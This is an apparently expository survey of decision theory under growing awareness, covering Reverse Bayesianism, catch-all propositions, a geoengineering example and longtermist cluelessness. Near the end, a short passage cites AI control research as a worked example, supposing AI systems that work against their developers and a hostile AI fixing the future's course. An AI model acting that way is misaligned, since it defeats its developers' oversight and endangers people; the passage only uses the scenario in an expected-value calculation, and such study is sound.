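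In the mist case, T is "sunny or cloudy", and the new credence in sunny given T is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, as before. In the humidity case, the old range of possibilities still covers everything, so T is certain and none of the old credences may change.

This argument is convincing as long as the new possibility has no bearing on how likely the old propositions are relative to each other. Becoming aware of mist gives the agent no reason to reconsider whether sun is more likely than cloud, but some other new possibilities do bear on such comparisons.

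### A new theory of light

Steele and Stefánsson use the example of special relativity. Nineteenth-century physicists had not thought of the theory, but they could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a physicist of the time is certain of the old theory and gives credence 0.9 to "it varies" and 0.1 to "it is constant". She then hears of special relativity, which implies that the speed is constant, and divides her credence equally between the two theories.

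| | Before | With the old theory | With relativity | After, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed varies | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Speed is constant | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The ratio has gone from 9:1 to 9:11, which violates Reverse Bayesianism. Awareness Rigidity still holds, because her credence that the speed varies, given the old theory, is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. She could have satisfied both rules only by giving relativity no credence, because any credence she gives it adds to "constant" and, under Awareness Rigidity, reduces "varies".

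So this example refutes Reverse Bayesianism as a general rule, but not the principle on which Bradley bases it. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational agent could violate Awareness Rigidity when her awareness grows purely by expansion.

A defender of the rule might answer that "the speed of light is constant" expresses a different proposition once people are aware of relativity, so no ratio between old probabilities has changed. Steele and Stefánsson think this is ad hoc and takes away most of the rule's appeal. If every new idea replaced all the old propositions, the rule would never apply to anything.

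Another defence divides the change into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the new possibility and keeps her ratios, and only then revises them. Steele and Stefánsson's everyday example shows the problem. You see your partner go into your best friend's house after she told you she had to work late, and you conclude they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This suggestion makes an affair seem less likely compared with mere friendship. On the two-step account, you would take in the suggestion without changing that comparison, and then change it although nothing further had happened.

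### The foreign film

Awareness Rigidity fails when the new thought refines the old possibilities. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a woman wonders what film her local cinema will show tonight. She knows it will be in French or German and will be a thriller or a comedy. Then she realises that the language might be easy or difficult, which matters because her French and German are poor. The owner is a simple-minded man, so she expects easy language. She also associates easy language with thrillers, so she now thinks a thriller is more likely.

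Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts with credence 0.5 in a thriller and 0.5 in a comedy. She now gives 0.8 to easy language, and her credence in a thriller is 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. Her overall credence in a thriller is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Awareness Rigidity requires it to stay at 0.5, because every old possibility has split into an easy and a difficult version and the old range still covers everything. Reverse Bayesianism also fails, because it requires the ratio of thriller to comedy to stay at 1, and the ratio has risen to about 1.6.

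One might object that she has only corrected a mistake. She already knew what the owner was like, so she should have expected a thriller from the start. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she could not have made the inference before, because it depends on the difficulty of the language, which she had not considered. They also ask why an agent should be conservative about a state of mind she now recognises as flawed. I would add that the first reply applies equally to much ordinary discovery, where a new concept connects facts that people already had.

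Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, gives a refinement case that needs no such link. You know nothing about your friend Jan's politics, so you give credence one third each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. Then you learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You still don't know how common any of these views is, so you give one quarter to each of the four, and your credence that Jan is a liberal rises from one third to one half. This reasoning is weak in that it depends on how finely you divide the options. If you then divided classical liberals into two groups, your credence that she is a liberal would rise again, to three fifths. But Pettigrew needs to claim only that such a response is permissible.

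### The coin and the singer

Mahtani's counterexample concerns a fair ten pence coin. You give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and because you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, you also give 0.5 to "lion". Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Reverse Bayesianism requires heads to stay as probable as tails and as probable as lion, so all three stay at 0.5. Lion then has all the probability of tails, which leaves zero for Stonehenge.

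The sensible response is to keep the credences in heads and tails at 0.5 each and divide the credence in tails, say into 0.4 for lion and 0.1 for Stonehenge. This also violates Awareness Rigidity. The old range of possibilities is now "heads or lion", and the credence in lion given that range is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, but Awareness Rigidity requires it to stay at 0.5.

Mahtani pairs this case with another that has the same structure but calls for the opposite answer, so a simple amendment to fit the first case would not solve the problem. You are staying in a flat that your friend Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You assign probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob, the only tenant you know of. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

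| | Coin | Singer |
|---|---|---|
| Before | heads 0.5; tails, always a lion, 0.5 | landlord 0.5; tenant, always Bob, 0.5 |
| A natural response | heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Ratio that stays the same | heads to tails | landlord to Bob |

Your old credences had the same pattern in both cases, so no rule based only on that pattern can give both answers. Mahtani concludes that the answer also depends on your earlier dispositions towards possibilities you were not consciously considering. Suppose you found out that there really was another tenant. You would be mildly surprised if this was your first visit to what looked like shared accommodation, and astonished if you had often stayed in the flat and the two had never mentioned anyone else. Mahtani thinks that an earlier attitude to the other tenant explains this difference in surprise.

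Your background beliefs about the flat might explain it just as well, since you could use them to form an opinion on the spot. The counterexample holds under either explanation. Mahtani's explanation also gives you little guidance when you choose, because you cannot consult an attitude that you don't know you have. She does not apply it to radically new concepts, where it is hardest to believe that you already had an attitude.

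### Why Steele and Stefánsson reject a general rule

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general conservative rule for awareness growth. They argue that an agent who thinks of something new cannot separate the credences this directly affects from those it leaves unchanged, as she can when she learns that a familiar proposition is true. In their model, a possibility is a combination of answers to all the basic questions the agent is considering. "French thriller" was a complete possibility for the filmgoer until she thought about difficulty, which split it into two. Every old proposition now consists of different possibilities, and any of its relations to other propositions may have changed.

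This explains why the two rules fail, but it does not prove that every other rule must fail. An agent's opinions are not all in doubt just because all the possibilities in the model have changed. The tenant who thinks of a sale, for example, has no reason to reconsider whether her neighbours will be noisy. Steele and Stefánsson themselves hesitate to read too much into the formalism.

They describe such cases with a principle they call Restricted Reverse Bayesianism. The ratio of A to B stays the same if two conditions hold:

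- Awareness Rigidity holds for A and for B.
- The new possibilities are evidentially irrelevant to A versus B. This means either that both have zero credence given the new possibilities, or that their ratio given the new possibilities equals their old ratio.

Let s be the agent's total credence in the new possibilities. Her new credence in A is (1 − s) × P(A), by Awareness Rigidity, plus s × P⁺(A given the new possibilities), and the same goes for B. The new credences in A and B keep their old ratio if the second terms are both zero or are also in that ratio. In the relativity example, the ratio of "varies" to "constant" given the new theory is 0 to 1, so the irrelevance condition fails. In the coin example, heads and lion are both impossible given Stonehenge, so the irrelevance condition holds, but Awareness Rigidity fails for lion.

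An earlier draft of the principle did not explicitly state the condition about Awareness Rigidity, and Mahtani's coin example showed why it was needed. In that example, the draft version would have kept heads as likely as lion and made tails more likely than heads. With both conditions in place, the conclusion follows by logic alone, so the principle is not a norm. An agent cannot use it to work out her new credences, because she has to know some of them already to tell whether the conditions hold.

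### Deciding which old proposition is which

Roussos tries to rescue Reverse Bayesianism by separating two tasks. The agent first revises her awareness, which includes deciding which of her new propositions correspond to which old ones. She extends her credences to the new propositions only after that. A version of Reverse Bayesianism that starts from the results of the first task can handle cases like Mahtani's.

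The coin example shows how this might work. "Tails" and "lion" used to mean the same outcome to you, but now you know that tails could also be Stonehenge. If you take your old 0.5 to have been about tails, you get the right answer by keeping heads and tails equally likely and dividing the probability of tails between lion and Stonehenge. In the flat example, you get the right answer by taking your old 0.5 to have been about Bob and keeping him as likely as the landlord.

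The rule now depends heavily on how the agent matches old propositions to new ones. Roussos's model leaves that choice open, but he proposes that she match them conservatively, preserving any earlier reasoning that the discovery has not affected. He spells this out only for a special case and calls the proposal partial. It also does not seem to help with the film, where the probability of "thriller" changes even though its meaning does not.

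### When old credences lose their authority

Pettigrew asks whether the standard arguments for conditionalisation also support a rule for awareness growth. He considers three pairs of arguments, each with one argument about practical gains and one about accuracy. All six support conditionalisation for learning, but they support three different rules for awareness growth.

According to one pair of arguments, an agent should adopt the plan for changing her credences that has the highest expected value in advance. She cannot calculate this value for awareness growth, because the possibilities she now considers don't specify what she will think of later. These arguments therefore don't constrain how her credences should change when her awareness grows.

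Another pair shows that an agent's present credences should be a weighted average of those she might later adopt. This requirement permits some very odd plans. Someone who has credence 0.5 that Jan is on the left could plan to lower it to 5/12 if she thinks of a distinction within the left, and to raise it to 7/12 if she thinks of one within the right. The plan meets the requirement because the average of 5/12 and 7/12 is 0.5.

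The last pair evaluates the new credences from the standpoint of the old ones. For refinement, this requires the agent to keep all her old credences in the old propositions, which would rule out moving from credences of one third to one quarter in Jan's case. For expansion, it requires nothing, because the old credences do not cover all the possibilities.

Pettigrew avoids the strict result by denying that an agent must always defer to her old credences. She must do so only as long as she still sees the world through them, and a new possibility can make her stop. This typically happens when she realises that she would have different credences if she had known of the possibility from the start. Usually only some of her credences are affected. If you discover that Jan might be a leftist, you may rethink your views on her politics, but not on how many white rhinos are left.

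This freedom can make an agent's credences less accurate overall. Suppose she raises her credence that it will rain from 0.3 to 0.7 without new evidence. If we measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth, the total for her two credences is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 whether or not it rains. The total would have been 0.50 if she had held 0.5 throughout. Pettigrew replies that by the time she reconsiders, she can no longer choose her earlier credence, and that 0.7 will be more accurate than 0.3 if it rains. He is right about that, but he also holds that no norm governs when old credences should lose their authority. An agent can then drop an inconvenient opinion whenever she stops identifying with it, which is close to the whim that Peden worried about.

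### Doubt about the starting point

In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) shows that an agent may seem to break the rule only because she was slightly unsure of her original credences. She has two candidate sets of credences for a proposition p, and acts on whichever she thinks more probable. If she gives 0.9 to the set on which p has a probability of 1/2, and 0.1 to the set on which it has a probability of 2/3, she acts on 1/2.

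Then she becomes aware of another proposition, q. Reverse Bayesianism does not settle how to divide p and not-p between q and not-q, so each candidate may have several acceptable successors. Suppose the favoured candidate has ten successors, which split its 0.9 into 0.09 each. The other candidate has one, which keeps its 0.1. That successor gives 3/6 to "p and q" and 1/6 to each of the other three combinations, so p still has 2/3. It is now the most probable candidate, so she switches to it, and her credence in p jumps from 1/2 to 2/3. Every successor preserves the old ratios, and so do her opinions about the candidates, but an observer would see a violation of Reverse Bayesianism.

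The result depends on her using one candidate at a time. If she averaged them instead, her credence in p would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, both before and after. Schipper accepts that picking the most probable candidate is not purely Bayesian, and offers it as a generalisation for ideas that weaken an agent's confidence in her starting point. He still expects Reverse Bayesianism to be useful in economics, where many results depend on relative likelihoods.

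### What people do in experiments

Experiments suggest that people often keep their old probability ratios when something unforeseen happens. In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) found no systematic departure from Reverse Bayesianism when the new situation still contained elements of the old one. But when a change of regime was possible, people eventually gave up their old model for a completely different one. This fits the view that old ratios are worth keeping only while the assumptions behind them still hold, although experiments on how people revise their beliefs cannot settle how they should.

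In an earlier experiment, published in 2017, Ma and Schipper tested an assumption behind Karni and Vierø's derivation, that attitudes to risk stay the same when awareness grows. They could not reject the assumption. But as Schipper points out, their participants only became aware of additional outcomes in some lotteries, a much smaller change than learning of a theory like special relativity.

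## Deciding when one expects to have missed something, 2021 to 2026

People can often tell that they have probably overlooked some possibility, but they cannot predict which one, because predicting it would mean thinking of it. Steele and Stefánsson try to reconcile these two facts. When scientists in the late 1960s first sent information between computers the size of small houses, most people could not have foreseen pocket-sized computers with access to most of human knowledge. But anyone who knew how earlier inventions had turned out had reason to expect surprises of some kind. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that past experience can teach an agent to expect gaps in her awareness whenever a situation is new to her or unusually complex. She then needs a way to take that suspicion into account when she decides.

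### What a catch-all stands for

The obvious way to allow for missed possibilities is to add a catch-all. The tenant who has thought only of a higher rent and an unchanged rent could add "something else" to her list. An objective catch-all covers every possibility inconsistent with those she has thought of, while a subjective catch-all covers only the possibilities that she suspects she has left out but cannot specify.

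Steele and Stefánsson reject the objective catch-all as a general model of limited awareness. They worry that to understand "all the other ways the world might be", the agent would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, which by assumption she lacks. They don't object to the proposition's being abstract, since people reason with abstract propositions all the time. They also reject leaving the catch-all to the theorist and saying that the agent implicitly gives it a credence of zero, because that describes her from the standpoint of someone wiser, and they want to know what is rational from her own. An agent who suspects nothing has no catch-all in mind, so they reserve the subjective catch-all for agents who do suspect they have missed something.

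De Canson replies that orthodox Bayesians already have objective catch-alls and need not be embarrassed by them. Suppose a friend gives you a wrapped book. You think it might be a novel or a collection of poems, and you have never heard of short stories. The standard theory requires anyone with a credence in a proposition to have one in its negation too, so someone with a credence in rain must also have a credence in no rain. In the same way, you must have a credence that the book is neither a novel nor a collection of poems. That proposition is a catch-all, and you have a credence in it because of this general requirement, not because the theorist has added it to leave room for later discoveries.

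When you hear of short stories, you split the catch-all in two. If you gave 0.5 to a novel, 0.3 to poems and 0.2 to neither, you might divide the 0.2 into 0.15 for short stories and 0.05 for anything else. On this view all awareness growth is refinement, which de Canson describes as an increase in the agent's ability to tell possibilities apart. Every old proposition remains, so you avoid the problem, which Roussos had to solve, of matching old propositions to new ones.

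De Canson points out that you can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing its content, contrary to the usual complaint that nobody can sensibly give such a proposition a probability. If your friend loves experimental literature, the book is probably neither a novel nor a collection of poems. A physicist who knows how many theories her predecessors have abandoned may be confident that nobody has yet formulated the true one. Ordinary propositions can be just as obscure as catch-alls. A layperson told that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand neither any better than "some other theory".

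These replies answer the complaint about probabilities, and the book example also weakens Steele and Stefánsson's own objection. Understanding "neither a novel nor poems" requires understanding novels, poems and negation, but not surveying every other kind of book.

The refinement view works less well for an agent who doesn't suspect that she has missed anything. Someone who is certain that every book is a novel or a collection of poems gives "neither" a credence of zero, and however she splits zero, short stories get zero as well. Even if her certainty is irrational, she still has to respond when she hears of short stories, and conditionalisation cannot raise a credence from zero. Treating all growth as refinement also doesn't determine the new credences, since the filmgoer's case was a refinement and her old credences changed anyway. There is little left to dispute about agents who do suspect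 a gap, because Steele and Stefánsson also treat the growth such agents anticipate as the splitting of a catch-all.

### Solar geoengineering

Their main example is a policy maker who is considering solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed to combat climate change, and its possible side effects are mostly unknown. Steele and Stefánsson give no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. The policy maker has a credence of 0.9 that one of the events on her list will occur, and across those events geoengineering is better than abstaining by an average of 10 units of utility. She assigns the remaining 0.1 to a subjective catch-all, under which she expects geoengineering to be worse than abstaining by 100 units.

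| | Listed events | Catch-all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Advantage of geoengineering | 10 | −100 | |
| Credence × advantage | 9 | −10 | −1 |

She should abstain, although geoengineering is the better option as far as she can foresee. With these utilities, abstaining is better whenever her credence in the catch-all is above one eleventh, or about 0.09. Expected utility is enough to justify her caution, without a special rule for the unknown, as long as she includes the catch-all in the calculation.

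An observer can also infer from her choices how she evaluates the catch-all. If she prefers geoengineering under every event on her list but abstains overall, she must expect geoengineering to be worse than abstaining under the catch-all. If the observer also knows her credences and the advantage of 10, he can infer that she expects it to be worse by more than 90.

The same method works inside a single event. Suppose the policy maker thinks that geoengineering might cause severe smog, and that it would still be better than abstaining by 2 if it did. Assuming there is smog, she gives a credence of 0.8 to smog being the only side effect, in which case she thinks geoengineering would be better by 6. She gives the other 0.2 to smog together with something she cannot name. Since 0.8 × 6 is 4.8, this second possibility must contribute −2.8 to bring the total down to 2. Dividing −2.8 by 0.2 gives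 −14, so she expects geoengineering to be worse than abstaining by 14 if the second possibility comes about. The method fails if she suspects that every event on her list includes further differences she has not identified, because she then has no fully described case to compare with the rest.

### Where the numbers come from

The decision depends on the 0.1 and the −100. Steele and Stefánsson think the policy maker can arrive at such figures much as she arrives at any others. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work can allow for "some unusual road incident" without asking whether it will be a collision or a flock of swooping magpies. Likewise, the policy maker may expect the catch-all to be bad because the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have harmed natural and social systems in the past.

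Other writers treat unknown outcomes as a special case. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that an agent can evaluate outcomes she has no acquaintance with, and thinks she can at most go by the value of discovery itself. Karni and Vierø, who published a model of anticipated awareness growth in 2017, suggest that an agent's evaluation of a catch-all expresses how much she likes being surprised.

This suits an arts festival, where part of the appeal is finding artists one did not know existed, but not geoengineering, where even a policy maker who loves surprises has reason to fear one that affects the whole planet. Steele and Stefánsson accept that an agent's attitude to surprise matters more than usual when she expects her awareness to grow, but they hold that she can base her decision on other considerations too.

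They are right about that, but past experience may not settle the matter, because the result can depend on which technologies the policy maker compares with geoengineering, and the theory gives no rule for choosing them. If one in ten comparable technologies brought a disastrous surprise, the expected advantage of geoengineering is −1. If she uses a wider group and finds that only one in twenty did, the advantage is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and she should go ahead.

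### Agreeing with one's more aware self

Steele and Stefánsson next ask whether rationality constrains these credences. In their example, someone deciding whether to go to the beach gives credence 0.4 to sunny weather, 0.4 to cloudy weather and 0.2 to some other weather that she has not thought of. They propose a rule called Awareness Reflection. If an agent predicts that nothing will happen between now and some later time except that she becomes more aware, then her credence in any proposition she can now consider should equal the credence she expects to have then, meaning the probability-weighted average of the credences she might have.

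| Possible later credences in other weather, equally likely | Average | Does a credence of 0.2 now satisfy the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.3 | no |

The informal argument is that her later self is as rational and well informed as she is, and is aware of more. If she expects that person to be more confident of other weather on average, she should raise her credence now rather than wait. She need not defer to her later self if she expects something to disturb her judgement in the meantime, such as a mind-altering drug or a festival so overwhelming that it changes her whole system of beliefs. The rule excludes such cases because her awareness would not be the only thing that had changed.

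The formal version, which they adapt from Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle of 1984, concerns conditional credences. Let P be her present credences and P⁺ a set of credences she might have later. Then for any proposition A that she can already consider:

P(A given that her later credences are P⁺) = P⁺(A)

The averaging version follows from this if she can list all the credences in A she might have later. Her present credence in A is the sum, over these possible later credences, of her credence that she will have each one multiplied by her credence in A given that she will. The rule lets her replace that conditional credence with the later credence, which gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2 in the first row of the table.

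### The sure-loss argument

Steele and Stefánsson also show that an agent who breaks the rule will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose her money. They work through the case where her present credence is too high. In the second row of the table, her present credence is too low, so the bets below reverse theirs.

She thinks her later credence in other weather is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Suppose her present credence in other weather is 0.1 on the assumption that her later credence will be 0.1, and 0.3 on the assumption that her later credence will be 0.5. Her overall present credence is then 0.2, and the 0.3 breaks the rule. A bookmaker now offers her three bets at prices she considers fair.

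| Bet | Price | Why the price seems fair |
|---|---|---|
| She sells a bet that pays $100 if her later credence is 0.5 and the weather is neither sunny nor cloudy | $15 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 |
| She sells a bet that pays $30 if her later credence is 0.1 | $15 | 0.5 × 30 |
| She buys a bet that pays $20 if her later credence is 0.5 | $10 | 0.5 × 20 |

She has received $30 and paid $10, so she is $20 ahead. If her later credence is 0.1, she must pay $30 on the second bet and loses $10 overall.

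If it turns out to be 0.5, she collects $20 on the third bet and has $40. The bookmaker then offers her a new bet that pays $100 if the weather is neither sunny nor cloudy. With her new credence she thinks $50 a fair price, so she buys the bet and is $10 down. If the weather is neither sunny nor cloudy, she wins $100 on the new bet and owes $100 on the first one. If it is sunny or cloudy, neither bet pays anything, so she loses $10 in every case.

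Like the Dutch book argument for probabilities, this one assumes that her credences fix her prices and that a sure loss is a sign of irrationality. It also requires her to have definite credences about what her later credences will be and to be certain that nothing will disturb her judgement. Steele and Stefánsson admit that these last two conditions are demanding. One might object that she cannot describe what she is going to think of. They answer that she only has to predict how it will affect her credences in propositions she already understands.

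This answer shows that the rule can apply, but not that it will help much. The policy maker may keep her credence of 0.1 in the catch-all if she thinks it will later be 0.05 or 0.15 with equal chance. She could equally have a credence of 0.05 and expect 0 or 0.1 with equal chance, and then she would go ahead. The rule permits both pairs because it requires only that her present credence and her predictions agree. Steele and Stefánsson concede that one can read the rule as only describing how a rational agent reaches her present credences, by averaging the better-informed ones she might come to have. They still find it surprising that anticipated awareness growth so closely resembles ordinary anticipated learning. The conservationist's credences before the news about the drought followed the same pattern.

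In her review of *Beyond Uncertainty*, Magdalen Elmitt (2023) judges that the book's positive proposal leaves several questions open but gives others a foundation to build on. She notes that the two reflection rules, for credences and for preferences, concern agents who anticipate rather specifically how their awareness will grow. Few agents deciding about something like geoengineering could list the later credences that the argument requires.

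### Why Reverse Bayesianism can fail while this rule holds

Awareness Reflection constrains only the average of an agent's possible later credences, whereas Reverse Bayesianism constrains each of them. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the difference with the beach example.

| | Sunny | Cloudy | Other weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Later, first possibility (0.5) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
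| Later, second possibility (0.5) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The averages match her present credences, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection. But she now thinks sunny and cloudy weather equally likely, and she is certain that she will later think one of them three times as likely as the other, so she expects to violate Reverse Bayesianism whatever happens. She cannot plan to follow Reverse Bayesianism and still violate Awareness Reflection, because she would then expect only to split the catch-all and leave all her old credences as they are, and the averages would match.

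If she cares only about her average later credence, she will act like someone who expects no change. But if she dislikes being uncertain about her own later opinions, she may stay home to avoid arriving at the beach just as she becomes convinced it will be cloudy.

### Preferences

The counterpart for preferences is Preference Awareness Reflection. If an agent predicts that she will only become more aware, she should not predict that her ranking of two actions will differ from her present one. She may still think a reversal is possible. The policy maker can abstain now while thinking it equally likely that the advantage of geoengineering will later look like 9 or −11, because the average, −1, is negative, but she cannot abstain while expecting an average of 4.

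In support of this rule, Steele and Stefánsson consider someone who prefers going to the beach but predicts that she will prefer to stay at home once she knows what the other weather might be. She would pay now to rule out staying at home later, and so she would pay to act on less awareness instead of more. Paying to restrict one's own later choices can be sensible. A father who remembers the sleepless nights with his toddlers may have a vasectomy in case he is later tempted to have another child. But he is better placed to judge now, before the memory fades, whereas the beachgoer will be better placed later, when she is aware of more.

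The rule does not apply if the experience changes the agent's basic values. Steele and Stefánsson say planetary geoengineering might change the global community's basic values, so the rule may not apply in the example that matters most to them. A policy maker can still calculate the expected advantage of geoengineering with a catch-all, but she cannot assume that those who live with the result will judge it by her present values.

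### Decisions about the far future

Disagreement about catch-alls also matters to longtermists, who think that the effects of our actions on the far future are especially important morally. Nobody has thought of most of those effects. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, think an agent can give a catch-all a probability and a utility and then maximise expected value as usual.

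DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, includes a catch-all in his model but denies that anyone can evaluate it precisely enough to guide such decisions. He represents an altruist's beliefs with a set of probability distributions over the catch-all and more detailed versions of the outcomes she can think of. One strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every distribution in the set. In the geoengineering example, suppose the policy maker can say only that the catch-all might make geoengineering anything from 100 worse to 100 better. Geoengineering's expected advantage then lies between −1 and 19, so she cannot rank the two options.

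DiGiovanni expects such wide ranges because the considerations that come to mind are not a random sample of those that matter. They depend on what people find interesting, whom they talk to and what they read. An altruist who discovers a new objection to her favourite project should perhaps become more pessimistic about what she has still not discovered. But how much more depends on how likely she was to discover objections rather than points in favour, and DiGiovanni sees no principled way to work that out. Steele and Stefánsson's appeal to past surprises helps her little, because nobody has seen all the effects of any action over the whole future.

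DiGiovanni concludes that altruists who want to do the most good impartially should suspend judgement about which strategy is better. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, extends this conclusion to comparisons that rest on rules of thumb instead of explicit models. It adds that the argument does not imply that nothing we do matters.

DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who don't think any plausible degree of imprecision defeats the case for longtermism. His main worked example is AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they work against their developers. In one calculation, this research lowers the chance that a hostile AI fixes the course of the future by 2 percentage points and raises the chance that benevolent humans do so by 1 point. If a future shaped by benevolent humans is worth 2 on his scale, the research has a net value of 0.0058. If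 that future is worth only 0.2, the net value is −0.0122. The sign depends on the value of an outcome already on the list, which supports de Canson's point that catch-alls are not the only propositions that are hard to evaluate.
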